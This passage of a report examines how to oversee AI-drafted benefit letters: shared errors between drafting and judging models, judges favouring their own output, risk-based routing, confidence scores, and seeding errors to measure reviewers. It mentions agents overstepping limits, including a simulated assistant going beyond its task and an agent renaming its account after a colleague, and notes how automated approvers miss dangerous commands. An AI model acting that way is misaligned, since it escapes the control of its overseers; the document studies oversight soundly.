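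The researchers also had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for how accurate those models were. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a small Qwen model right on 71% of questions and a larger Llama model right on 67%, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%.

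Kim and colleagues explain that a judge that would itself give a wrong answer will mark that answer correct when another model gives it, and will mark the right answer wrong. If the drafter and the automated approver at the letters office both treat a claimant's appeal deadline as 30 days when it is 60, the approver will pass letters with the wrong deadline and send back any with the right one.

Both studies used models that are now old, and today's models are much more accurate. Ron and colleagues' experiment, which included far newer models, suggests that shared errors remain common. But even if the drafter's and checker's errors become more similar, more faulty letters won't necessarily escape. If a better model halved the drafter's error rate in the example above while the ratio rose from 1.9 to 2.5, about 11 faulty letters per 1,000 would escape instead of 17. The office would still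 benefit, but less than it would expect from halving the error rate.

### Does a model favour its own writing?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then judge summaries by themselves, each other and people. All three models favoured their own summaries. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text better, the models' preference for it grew in proportion.

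This suggests that recognition causes the preference, although Panickssery and colleagues accept that they haven't proved it. The judgements were also unstable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2 in 89%.

Later work has questioned how much of this is bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a model may give its own answers higher marks because they are better, and proposes comparing its marks with a separate, trusted judgement. Another check is whether a model favours its own family more than other judges favour that family. The differences were small in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harder on its own.

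*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) most carefully separates a model's bias toward its own work from the quality of that work. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated all 300 selections without knowing which were their own. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

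The researchers then labelled selections for the judges as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The judges scored selections labelled as their own about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. All ten models showed this effect.

The models only picked items from a list, which removed differences in writing style, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would be impartial about a letter in its own style. But it does give the office a good reason to leave the drafter's identity out of the approver's prompt, which takes no extra work. Hiding who wrote the letter won't help with shared mistakes, because an approver that makes the same 30-day deadline error as the drafter will accept that deadline whoever wrote the letter.

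### Two nurses, one answer

A checker can also lose independence in a simpler way, when the first person tells them the answer. In a study published in 2020, Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses, but the second nurse checked only 36 of them, or 1%, independently. For 92.5%, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second, such as the calculated dose.

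When double-checking was compulsory, doses that were double-checked were not significantly less likely to contain an error than doses that weren't. When it was optional, the doses nurses chose to double-check contained fewer errors, but those nurses or doses may have differed in other ways. The study shows that a hospital can have very high compliance with a double-checking rule and almost no independent checks. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to show how well independent checking works.

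A reviewer who reads the draft before opening the file is in much the same position as the second nurse. This is another reason for reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. Ghanem predicts that the coincident-failure ratio will be higher when reviewers see the machine's answer first, but presents this as a hypothesis that still needs direct testing.

He also expects a person and a model to share fewer mistakes than two models do, because people and models learn from different material in different ways. Part of his evidence comes from image recognition, which is fairly different from reading benefit letters. Altered images that reliably fool image classifiers affect people only under severe time pressure, and even then much less than they affect the classifiers.

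Anthropic's experiment gives a more direct comparison, although it involves two checkers instead of a drafter and a checker. As described earlier, its testers did worse on the commands that the automated approver missed, but this barely raises the ratio. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 100 dangerous commands. They actually both missed 110, which gives a ratio of 1.1. Even if the testers had approved every dangerous command the approver missed, the ratio would have been only 1.16, because they missed so many commands overall.

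### What each kind of checker can catch

The easiest way to check a draft is to run the drafting model again. This can catch a random slip, but not a mistake that the model makes consistently. When Litvak ran general-purpose models three times on the same papers, which contained planted errors, the extra runs found no more of those errors.

Agreement between runs can also be misleading. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics, using eight set-ups. In 191 cases, about 21% of those where all eight set-ups agreed, their label differed from the one human coders had chosen. The human coders may sometimes have been wrong, but eight matching answers from one model don't show which label is right.

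When an office uses several different models, the result depends on how it combines their answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so that option could win the vote.

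The office could instead send a letter back if any one of its checkers objects. In Litvak's test, this rule would have caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, compared with 71 for the best single system. But the misses of the 11 systems on the leaderboard were still far from independent. If the systems had missed errors independently at their measured rates, they would almost certainly have caught all 100 between them.

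Combining objections from several checkers also combines their false alarms. The 11 systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers. Many were presumably repeats, and Litvak didn't measure how many were correct. If the letters office used five automated checkers and each wrongly objected to a different 2% of sound letters, it would send back almost 10% of them, or about 97 letters a day.

An ordinary program that applies a fixed rule doesn't share the drafting model's errors, because it hasn't learned what a letter usually contains. But it catches only what its rule covers. It can, for example, compare the amount in each letter with the payments database, or confirm that each refusal states the appeal deadline. Suppose 12 of the day's 30 faulty letters contain a wrong amount. A program that compares amounts would stop all 12, provided that the database is right, but none of the other 18.

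Ghanem recommends such tools wherever they exist, and gives an example of how much AI systems can do when clear tests are available. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted security flaws without human help. No comparable test exists for most faults in a benefit letter, such as a poor reason for refusing a claim.

A person who reads the file and decides the claim before seeing the draft can catch some of the remaining mistakes. They may notice the second request, or know that a hospital stay can excuse a missed deadline, but this check takes much longer.

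| Checker | What it can catch | What is likely to get through |
|---|---|---|
| The same model again | Random slips | Anything the model consistently gets wrong |
| A different model | Errors peculiar to the first model | Errors that many models share, and errors in sources that both read |
| Several models, any of which can object | Faults that at least one of them recognises | Faults that none recognises, including some omissions |
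| A program with a fixed rule | Every fault the rule covers, if its data are right | Everything else |
| A person who judges first | Overlooked requests and unusual circumstances | Faults the person lacks the time or skill to find |

These checkers work best together because they miss different faults. If the fixed-rule program checks amounts and deadlines, reviewers can spend their 2.1 minutes on the claimant's request and the reasons for the decision. But the office shouldn't assume that the gains will add up, because a second model that catches half of all faults when tested alone may catch far fewer of those that the first checker missed.

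### When the rule itself is wrong

Every check described so far compares a letter with a reference, such as a payment record or a written policy. Suppose that under the office's policy, anyone who misses the deadline loses the payment, and whoever wrote it forgot about people in hospital. A letter refusing a hospital patient's late claim follows the policy, so a checker that compares letters with the policy will pass it.

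Ghanem argues that people are still needed to deal with this kind of error. An automated check can show whether an output meets its specification, but in his view, whoever the system is for has the right to decide what the specification should require, even though they may decide badly.

Ghanem's claim about entitlement is convincing. A benefits office acts under rules made by a legislature, and a model that quietly added an exception for hospital patients would be changing those rules without authority, even if the exception were a good one. But the office can also check the policy itself, which makes Ghanem's other claim, that no check of the output alone can detect an error in the requirements, less important. A model could help find bad rules by comparing the policy with the legislation, which might allow an exception, or by identifying that most successful appeals come from people who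 were in hospital.

Ghanem's evidence only partly supports his view. He notes that the coding agents' shared failures were concentrated where the specification was hard or ambiguous. One clause about angles did allow two readings that gave different results in borderline cases, and someone with authority has to choose between them. But the most common shared mistake was the wrong circle, and the specification was clear enough for a correct reference program to expose it without anyone deciding what the specification should require.

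He says two other functions also remain with people, answering for the system's results and being able to stop it. He acknowledges that the first depends on current law, which a legislature could change. Together, the three functions require someone at the letters office to be responsible for the policy and have the authority to correct it, and they require a way for reviewers to tell that person about the hospital patients. They don't require a person to approve each output. Whether anyone should also read all 1,000 letters depends on how many faults that would catch.

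## Choosing which outputs a person must read

The letters office has 2,100 minutes of reviewing time a day. If a proper check takes 10.5 minutes, reviewers can properly check only 200 of the 1,000 letters. *Flow-by-Flow* uses a coverage ratio for this, the reviewer time available divided by the time needed to review every output properly. The office's ratio is 20%. Any organisation below 100% must leave some outputs unread or read each one less thoroughly, and so far the office has done the second.

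Suppose a program gives each draft a risk score, reviewers read the 200 riskiest letters, and the other 800 go out unread. If those 200 contain 21 of the day's 30 faulty letters, reviewers catch about 18 of them under the search model used earlier. About 12 faulty letters go out, including nine that nobody has read, compared with 20 when reviewers read all 1,000.

| What reviewers read | Minutes per letter | Faulty letters among them | Caught | Escapes |
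|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 letters | 2.1 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 200 chosen by a good score | 10.5 | 21 | 18 | 12 |
| 200 chosen by a weak score | 10.5 | 12 | 10 | 20 |
| 200 chosen at random | 10.5 | 6 | 5 | 25 |

Using a score to choose which letters to read closely is better than reading every letter quickly only if the chosen letters include more than about 39% of the faulty ones. Random selection captures only 20%, so it does worse than reading everything, because reviewers find the most faults in the first minutes of a check. Spending five times as long on a letter makes the reviewer only about 2.6 times as likely to find a fault in it.

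The 39% figure is based on a fault taking five minutes to find on average. If it took one minute, a quick check would catch 88% of faults, and the score would have to capture 88% of the faulty letters to match that. If it took 20 minutes, capturing 24% would be enough. The model also assumes that reviewers spend every minute searching. If they spent the first minute and a half opening the file and finding the right page, quick checks would catch only 11% of faults, and even checking 200 letters chosen at random would catch more (17%). An office should therefore measure how long its reviewers take to start checking.

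According to the search theory behind *Counting the Bandages*, the best plan is to search only where a fault is likely enough, and to leave the same chance of a missed fault everywhere searched. After 10.5 minutes each, about 1.3% of the 200 routed letters still contain a missed fault, compared with 1.1% of the 800 unread ones, so every minute is still better spent on the routed letters. Once the office has more than about 11.2 minutes for each routed letter, it should start spreading the extra time over the rest.

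### Who sets the cut-off

Busy reviewers tend to read less than they planned to. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model reviewers whose time spent on one output delays everything else in the queue. As the queue grows, the reviewers' best response is to raise the risk threshold for checking an output, and to check outputs above it less carefully. Some of the errors they miss then come back as complaints and corrections, which lengthen the queue again.

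This result is theoretical, but it is a good reason not to let reviewers adjust the cut-off on a bad day. If a manager sets the cut-off and records every change, the office at least knows when it has decided to read fewer outputs.

Routing also changes who waits. If letters arrive at random times and reviewers are as busy as before, the formula in the paper implies that a routed letter would wait about five times as long for a reviewer as letters did when reviewers read them all. The other 800 letters wouldn't wait at all. A claimant whose case the program flags as risky would therefore wait longer, even if her letter was correct.

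### Which letters deserve a reader

The likelihood of error isn't enough to choose by, because some errors matter much more than others. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem decides how much autonomy to allow an action by asking:

- how much harm it does if it is wrong
- whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it
- how the time available compares with the time a competent person needs to review it
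- whether there is an independent way to check it.

His further criterion, for security, is whether an attacker could influence the action's inputs. He considers reversibility the most important of the five because it "converts an error into a cost". He designed the framework for software security and leaves each organisation to decide what counts as high or low. A routing rule also needs to account for the likelihood of error, which isn't on his list.

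The search model's earlier formula for how much the first minute of checking saves combines most of these criteria. Harm and irreversibility increase the loss from a fault that escapes review, and ease of verification shortens the time needed to find one.

Suppose 5% of renewal notices are faulty, and each fault wastes 60 minutes because the claimant has to phone for a new letter. Suppose also that 2% of refusals are faulty, and each fault causes a loss equivalent to 3,000 minutes in appeals and lost income. With the earlier values of 5 minutes to find a fault and 10 to repair it, the first minute spent reviewing a renewal saves half a minute on average, while the first minute spent on a refusal saves about 12. If reviewers chose letters using a score that predicted only the chance of error, they would read the renewals first.

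The formula leaves out urgency. If a claimant needs an emergency payment today and the review queue is two days long, waiting for a check could do more harm than the error it might find. The office could pay first and check afterwards, as long as it could recover a wrong payment without causing hardship.

An output that is easy to verify may not need a human reader, since a fixed-rule program can check the amounts. Ten minutes of reading also won't help much if nothing in the file could show that a statement is wrong.

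### The model's own confidence

The easiest risk score to obtain is the drafting model's confidence. An office can have the model rate its confidence in each answer, or use the probability the model assigned to that answer, and send reviewers every output that scores below a cut-off.

Yorke tried a version of the second method on the 1,200 parliamentary questions described earlier, flagging every label with a score below 0.99. With the default set-up, this flagged 36.0% of labels. The rest matched the human coders' labels 83.6% of the time, compared with 69.6% for all labels, so the flagged labels contained about 65% of the mismatches. When the model had to reason step by step before answering, the same rule flagged only 0.9% of labels. The unflagged labels matched 68.7% of the time, almost the same as the 68.5% for all labels. Across eight set-ups with very similar accuracy, the share flagged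 ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

With a score as good as the default set-up's, the letters office would send reviewers 360 letters, and they would catch about 45% of all faults instead of 34%. But if someone then asked the model to reason first, perhaps hoping for better drafts, reviewers might receive only nine letters a day under the same review rule.

Yorke took the score from one position in the model's output, and that position may come before the final answer when the model reasons first. The step-by-step result may therefore reflect poor measurement rather than overconfidence. An office could easily make the same mistake. The experiment shows which outputs would reach reviewers, but it doesn't show what they would catch because no reviewers took part.

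Asking a model for its confidence gives mixed results. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a strong overall relationship between stated confidence and accuracy, but confidence didn't change enough with difficulty, and models tended to be overconfident on logical reasoning. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one narrow task. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that two models beat its human tester at judging their own accuracy, but that newer models didn't always improve on older ones.

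Routing only needs the scores to put letters in roughly the right order. If a model is ten points too confident about every letter, the office can move the cut-off, but no cut-off will help if the model is equally confident about good and bad letters. Models also tend to give round numbers, so hundreds of letters might tie at 95%, and the office couldn't use the scores to rank them.

Confidence is a particularly poor guide to consistent mistakes. If a model gives the appeal deadline as 30 days when it is 60, it will probably do so with the same confidence in every letter. The office should therefore also use information from outside the model, such as whether the claimant made two requests or which types of letter have had errors before. It should also test the score on letters chosen at random, because errors that reviewers find in routed letters can't show which errors the score misses.

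### Flags and ordinary review together

A risk score identifies which case a reviewer should open but not where in it to look. A flag points to a specific problem, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip, but only if the software can recognise that kind of problem. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates both methods for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the programme's benefit costs, so many states want to check cases before paying.

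The simulation used real records of payment errors from 48 states and the District of Columbia, 27 of which started with error rates at or above 6%. Risk scores alone brought 25 of these below 6%, and AI flags alone brought 19 below it. The combined method, in which reviewers check every flag and then search the riskiest unflagged cases, brought 26 below it. Where both the combined method and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone cost about seven times as much at the median.

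The cost gap depends heavily on assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that four in five flags would be real, and that reviewers would spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80% of the real errors. He assumed that checking one part of a case without a flag would take ten minutes and correct its errors half the time. At those rates, a reviewer would correct about 7.7 flagged errors an hour, but at most three parts of a case by ordinary review, even if every part contained an error. The combined method stayed cheaper in most places when he varied the assumptions one at a time, but nobody has yet shown that AI can flag SNAP errors this well.

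The two methods find different errors, which is the more useful result for the letters office. AI can't flag income that an applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file contradicts the application. In Massachusetts, flags alone were not enough to get the state below 6%, even after every detectable error had been found. They would have been enough in all 27 places if AI could detect a broader set of errors, and in only 14 if it could detect a narrower set.

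The simulation also shows a danger in flags. Flagged cases were not searched further, which is one reason even the combined method left the District of Columbia just short of the target. Likewise, a reviewer at the letters office who clears a flag about the amount may feel she has finished checking the letter. The office could set aside some time to check the unflagged parts of flagged letters, but another version of the simulation that did this generally left more errors uncorrected for the same staff time.

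Breast screening provides better evidence, from a large randomised trial of routing. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that in Sweden's MASAI trial, an AI system scored mammograms from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10 and one radiologist read the rest, while mammograms in the control group had the standard two readings. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that this reduced reading work by 44%, while detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women.

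Cancers that appeared between screenings, a sign of what the readers missed, fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000. The 12% in AusDoc's headline is the point estimate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore shows that the new method was no worse on this measure, which is what it set out to test, but not that it was better. It also doesn't isolate the effect of routing, because the radiologists used the AI as a reading aid too. Most importantly for the letters office, one radiologist still read every low-risk image in full, so MASAI supports dropping a second check, which is a smaller step than dropping the only one.

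### Approving a plan

A person can also approve a whole plan instead of each output. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs laboratory experiments. Before the agent starts, a scientist sees the samples it may use, its objective, its budget and its method, and approves or rejects them together. After approval, the software checks each step against those limits without requiring further approval.

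At the letters office, this would suit an annual increase in benefits. A reviewer could approve the new rates, the list of claimants and some sample letters, and a program could check that each letter followed the approved rule. She would have time to examine the rule properly, and as described earlier, Claude Code users object to plans much more often than to single commands. But if she misses a fault in the rule, it goes into every letter.

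A good plan can also go wrong later. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced where the fault entered in 95 failed agent runs. Only 37 of the faults arose while the agent was setting up or planning the task, and some of those came from plans it made after it had started. Most of the others arose as it carried out steps or interpreted the results, which a reviewer who approved only the initial plan would not see. The median fault still entered only 18% of the way through the run, which seems to favour checking early. An AI model did the tracing, so the exact counts are uncertain.

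### Limits set in advance

Another option is to let the system act freely within set limits and require approval for anything else. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, an agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project without approval. It needs approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory or to submit a job. Ghanem recommends a similar "action envelope" of reversible actions. An accountable person sets its boundaries, and staff audit a sample of the actions afterwards. The letters office might let its system send acknowledgements and appointment reminders without approval, but not refusals.

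Limits need to apply to the whole task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of two agents that share a task with a limit of one purchase. If each agent has its own limit of one, they can buy two items without either exceeding it. Similarly, two agents at the letters office could each send the same claimant an emergency payment.

It can be hard to know what is reversible. According to Wang and colleagues, restoring the agent to its state just before the fault wouldn't have been enough in 60 of the 95 failed runs. Often the fault lay in a plan that the agent would have repeated. In one simulated office, an agent needed to reach a colleague. It renamed its own account after him, messaged someone else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Restoring the agent's memory wouldn't have changed the account name back. An organisation should test whether it can undo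 an action before it lets a system take that action unreviewed.

Someone also has to make a real decision when setting the limits. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. One group was asked to approve or block each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted actions that people blocked was about 20 percentage points lower in the group that used them.

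The main problem was what participants approved when prompted, rather than bad rules running automatically. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions when the prompts appeared. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of the unwanted ones. Yan can't fully explain this difference, because she compared whole designs rather than single features and the late recruits all joined the group with rules. Still, the study suggests that an "ask" rule offers little protection by itself. The letters office should decide in advance which letters may go out unread and which may not, and keep "ask" for cases that a reviewer has time to consider.

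### The price of not reading

Before the office stops reading a type of letter, it needs evidence that few of those letters are faulty. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below the 0.85% threshold, it would need the 352 clean audits mentioned earlier. *Counting the Bandages* stresses that the letters must all come from the same kind of work.

The audits have to be thorough, because a hurried auditor will report a sample as clean even when it contains faults. In the model, 23 minutes per letter is long enough to catch 99% of faults. At that pace, 352 audits take about 135 hours, or nearly four days' work for all five reviewers. Auditing ten letters a day would spread the work over about seven weeks and take 11% of the office's reviewing time, so about two more faults would escape among the routed letters every three days.

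A good system can easily fail this test. If 0.4% of letters were faulty, less than half the threshold, the chance of 352 clean audits would be only 24%. The office could instead plan to audit about 560 letters, which would support the same claim even if one were faulty.

The 800 unread letters in the example wouldn't qualify, because about 1.1% of them are faulty. Leaving them unread is the best use of too few reviewers, but that doesn't make it safe. The evidence also no longer applies if the supplier updates the model, the office changes its prompt or a new benefit brings in different claims, and the office then has to start counting again. Even without such changes, it should keep auditing a random sample of unread letters.

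### Claimants who want a person to decide

Some people would object to routing no matter how accurate it was. A claimant may feel that if the office cuts her income, it owes her a decision by someone who has considered her case and could have decided differently. On this view, the office wrongs her by sending her a letter that no staff member has read, even if every figure in it is correct.

The objection is serious, but it is a reason to add reviewers, not to check everything quickly. A reviewer who has 2.1 minutes and usually accepts the draft has hardly decided the case either. The objection also matters much more when the office refuses a claim, reduces a payment or has discretion than when a fixed rule gives a claimant everything she asked for. A person could make a real difference in the first group of cases but has little to decide in the second.

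The office should therefore send reviewers those letters whatever their risk score, and use routing for the rest. If 300 of the day's letters refuse or reduce a payment and the score already selects 100 of them, reviewing the other 200 for the same 10.5 minutes each would take another 2,100 minutes. The office would then need ten reviewers instead of five. A cheaper alternative is to let any claimant ask for a person to decide the case again, but the claimants who most need this may be the least likely to ask. The law may also settle part of the question, since the rules on solely automated decisions described earlier would apply to letters that nobody reads.

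## Testing whether a review step works

A manager at the letters office can't tell from the approval log whether reviewers are catching faulty drafts. If 3% of drafts are faulty, a perfect team approves 97% of letters, and a team that catches only a third of the faulty ones approves 99%.

To interpret an approval rate, the manager needs an estimate of the error rate that doesn't come from the reviewers. Suppose an auditor takes 400 random unreviewed drafts, checks each one thoroughly against the file, and finds 12 faulty. The estimated error rate is then 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%. If reviewers override 1% of drafts, they catch at most a third of the faulty ones, even if every override is right. If the true error rate is only 1.7%, they still catch at most 58%.

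An override rate of 3% would prove much less, because the reviewers may have overridden the wrong letters or changed only the greeting. The override rate can therefore reveal a failing review when it is low, but even a high rate doesn't show that a review works.

### What ordinary records show

Review time is the easiest thing to measure, and it works best as a minimum. A 200-word letter takes about 50 seconds to read, so a reviewer who approves it after 20 seconds hasn't read it all. Times above the minimum are weaker evidence, since a reviewer may leave a letter open while doing something else. Averages can also hide rushed reviews. If a reviewer spends 12 seconds on half of her letters and four minutes on the rest, her average is 2.1 minutes, but under the search model she catches 29% of faults, compared with 34% if she spent 2.1 minutes on every letter. Counting the approvals below the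 minimum and the letters for which nobody opened the file is more useful than averaging.

In a blind second review, a colleague checks the same letters without knowing what the first reviewer decided. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 faulty letters in a batch of 1,000, the second finds 15, and six are on both lists. The first reviewer caught six of the second's 15, which suggests a catch rate of 40%. If 12 is 40% of the total, the batch contains about 30 faulty letters.

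This method assumes that the two reviewers miss faults independently. If both are weak on hard letters, like the checker in the earlier example who caught 43% of the drafting chain's faults, they will find many of the same easy faults. The method would then put their catch rate at about 55% and the number of faults at 24 instead of 30.

If reviewers record their own answer before they see the draft, the office can also see what they do when the two differ. Suppose an auditor finds 20 cases in which the reviewer's own answer was right and the draft was wrong, and in 12 of them the reviewer switched to the draft's answer. These reviewers are deferring to the draft, and more time alone may not fix that. The overall disagreement rate is harder to interpret, because a low rate may mean that the drafts are good or that the reviewers make the same mistakes as the model. At three minutes per letter,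 recording answers for 50 letters a day would take about 7% of the office's reviewing time.

Appeals and corrections arrive late and come mostly from people who received too little. If one escape in 20 is reported, the office's 20 escapes a day lead to one correction. A manager who counted only corrections would report that 0.1% of letters were faulty, when the real figure is 2%. Corrections are more useful as examples, because each one shows a kind of fault that got past a reviewer.

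The office can't get its catch rate from published research either. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most empirical studies of oversight use controlled and largely artificial checking tasks, and that few examine how people oversee AI systems in their normal work.

### Seeding the queue

Seeding errors lets the office measure the catch rate directly, because it knows which letters are faulty. The seeded errors should resemble the drafting chain's real errors, in roughly the same proportions. The office can collect examples from corrections and from its audit of unreviewed drafts, then put each error into a letter that is otherwise sound.

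The office should insert each error at the step in the drafting chain where such errors normally start and let the later steps build on it. When the chain takes a wrong amount from an old record, the case summary usually contains that amount too. If the office changes the figure only in the finished letter, the summary still has the right one, and a reviewer can catch the error without opening the file.

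Reviewers should know that the office plants errors in some letters, but not when. These letters should arrive through the normal queue, at all hours and for every reviewer. Copies of recent cases work better than invented ones, because a made-up claimant with an odd reference number would give the test away. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also calls for matching items without faults, which show how often reviewers reject sound letters.

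Reviewers will approve some of the seeded letters, so the release program has to hold those letters back. It should identify them by case number, because correcting even a comma before approval changes the hash of the text, and a program that checked only for the old hash would send the letter. The program should also stop all letters if it can't read the list of seeded cases. Afterwards, staff need to delete the seeded letters from claimants' files and from any data they use to tune the drafting chain.

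A seeded error counts as caught only if the reviewer identifies it. A reviewer who rewrites a letter's greeting but leaves the wrong amount has missed the error, and so has one who sends the letter back for an unrelated reason. The office should then tell the reviewer the result, so that the reviewer can learn from any miss.

### 17 out of 50

Suppose the office seeds ten errors a day for five days and reviewers catch 17 of the 50. The estimated catch rate is 34%, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 48%. If 30 drafts a day are faulty, about 16 to 23 faulty letters go out each day. Seeding 200 errors would narrow the interval to about 28% to 41% if reviewers caught the same share.

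The overall catch rate can hide large differences between kinds of error. For example, reviewers might have caught 15 of 25 seeded wrong amounts but only two of 25 seeded overlooked requests, which is 34% overall. If 12 of the 30 real faults are wrong amounts and the rest are overlooked requests, reviewers would catch only about 29% of real faults at those rates.

Fifty errors are also too few to compare five reviewers. Each would see about ten, and someone who caught three of the ten might have a true catch rate anywhere from 11% to 60%.

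Seeding makes faults more common, and people miss more faults when faults are rare, so reviewers might catch more real faults during the test than they would without it. Ten seeded errors a day raise the share of faulty letters from 3% to about 4%, which probably matters little. But if the drafting chain improved until only three letters a day were faulty, ten seeded errors would more than quadruple the share. Any increase in real faults caught is a benefit while the seeding continues, and seeding takes only about 1% of reviewing time plus the work of preparing the letters. If the office stopped seeding, reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of faults than the test had measured.

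### Artificial bombs at the airport

Airports have used this method on a large scale for years, under the name threat image projection. The X-ray system adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the system displays a message that the threat was artificial, and the screener inspects the bag again with the picture removed. The system also alerts screeners when they miss an artificial threat.

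Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million artificial threats that 728 screeners saw at one airport over four years. The system aimed to add a threat to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

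Screeners who detected more of the artificial threats also did better in the covert tests, so the scores do measure detection skill. But screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than they found of the artificial threats. An office should likewise expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of real faults than of seeded ones.

Telling individual screeners apart took a lot of data. Each had to see about 100 artificial threats before roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80% if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching 80% took 214 threats on average. If the letters office needed the same number, each reviewer would take about five months to see them at two seeded errors a day.

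The test also became less informative over the four years. Average scores rose, most screeners ended up scoring near the maximum, and the number of threats needed for the 70% figure rose from 93 to 189. Screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognize the images, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

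Screeners may also learn to recognise artificial threats by how they look. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested this with 83 screeners and 600 images from a real airport. In about one image in six, the added object lay at an odd angle to the things around it, which made it easier to spot. The overall effect was small, as screeners would have missed an estimated 12.8% of threats without the odd angles, instead of 11.7%. The choice of bag mattered more, since leaving out the simplest bags lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points.

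This suggests that, for the letters office, seeded errors that are too easy to catch may be a bigger problem than ones that look artificial. The comparison is limited because a bomb is visible in the X-ray image, but a reviewer has to open the file to see that an amount is wrong.

Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see threats only through this system may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no artificial threat. A reviewer who questions an ordinary letter could make the same mistake on learning that it was not a test, so reviewers have to understand that such a letter may contain a real error.

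### Squirrels in a police report

Draft One, made by the police technology company Axon, turns audio from an officer's body camera into a draft police report. The officer is supposed to correct the draft before submitting it. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), a police force can have the software insert "obvious errors", such as a sentence about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. The officer can't submit the report or copy the full draft until these errors are gone.

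This encourages officers to read the draft, but it measures very little. An officer can delete the squirrels without noticing that the draft attributes a threat to the wrong person. If an officer misses an inserted error, the software refuses the report and the officer can look again. The log entries described in the guide cover requests for drafts and signed acknowledgements, but not how many inserted errors an officer missed at first. The feature is optional. According to the civil liberties group ACLU (2024), Axon's chief executive conceded that it was getting "not-great feedback".

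Another optional setting requires officers to change a minimum share of the words, between 10% and 40%. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer can reach the minimum without correcting anything. An officer with a perfect 400-word draft would still have to change 40 words at the lowest setting. A force that turns this setting on can no longer treat edits as evidence of review.

In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made the more basic criticism that Draft One didn't keep its drafts, so nobody could later compare what the AI had written with what the officer submitted. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", to spare customers "disclosure headaches". EFF pointed out that without the drafts, a police force couldn't tell whether its officers were correcting the AI's text or rubber-stamping it, or whether a false statement came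 from the officer or the software. EFF also reported that a bug had let officers get round the safeguards at least three times.

Axon has since partly answered this criticism. The guide announces a feature, planned for December 2025, that lets American police forces keep the original draft, as new legislation requires. The feature is off by default and doesn't save the officer's edited versions. The saved draft also lacks the inserted errors, because the software adds them after the AI has written it. A force that turns the feature on can compare the original draft with the final report and count the corrections, but it can't calculate a catch rate without knowing how many errors the draft contained.

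### What to record and what to watch

For each letter, the office should keep at least the input, the draft, the approved version, the reviewer's name, the time, and any changes with the reasons for them. It needs the draft to count overrides and the input so that a second reviewer can redo the case. To keep refusals quick, reviewers can choose a reason from a short list, with options such as "wrong amount" or "request not answered". The office should also record which version of the model produced the draft, since the catch rate may differ for the next version.

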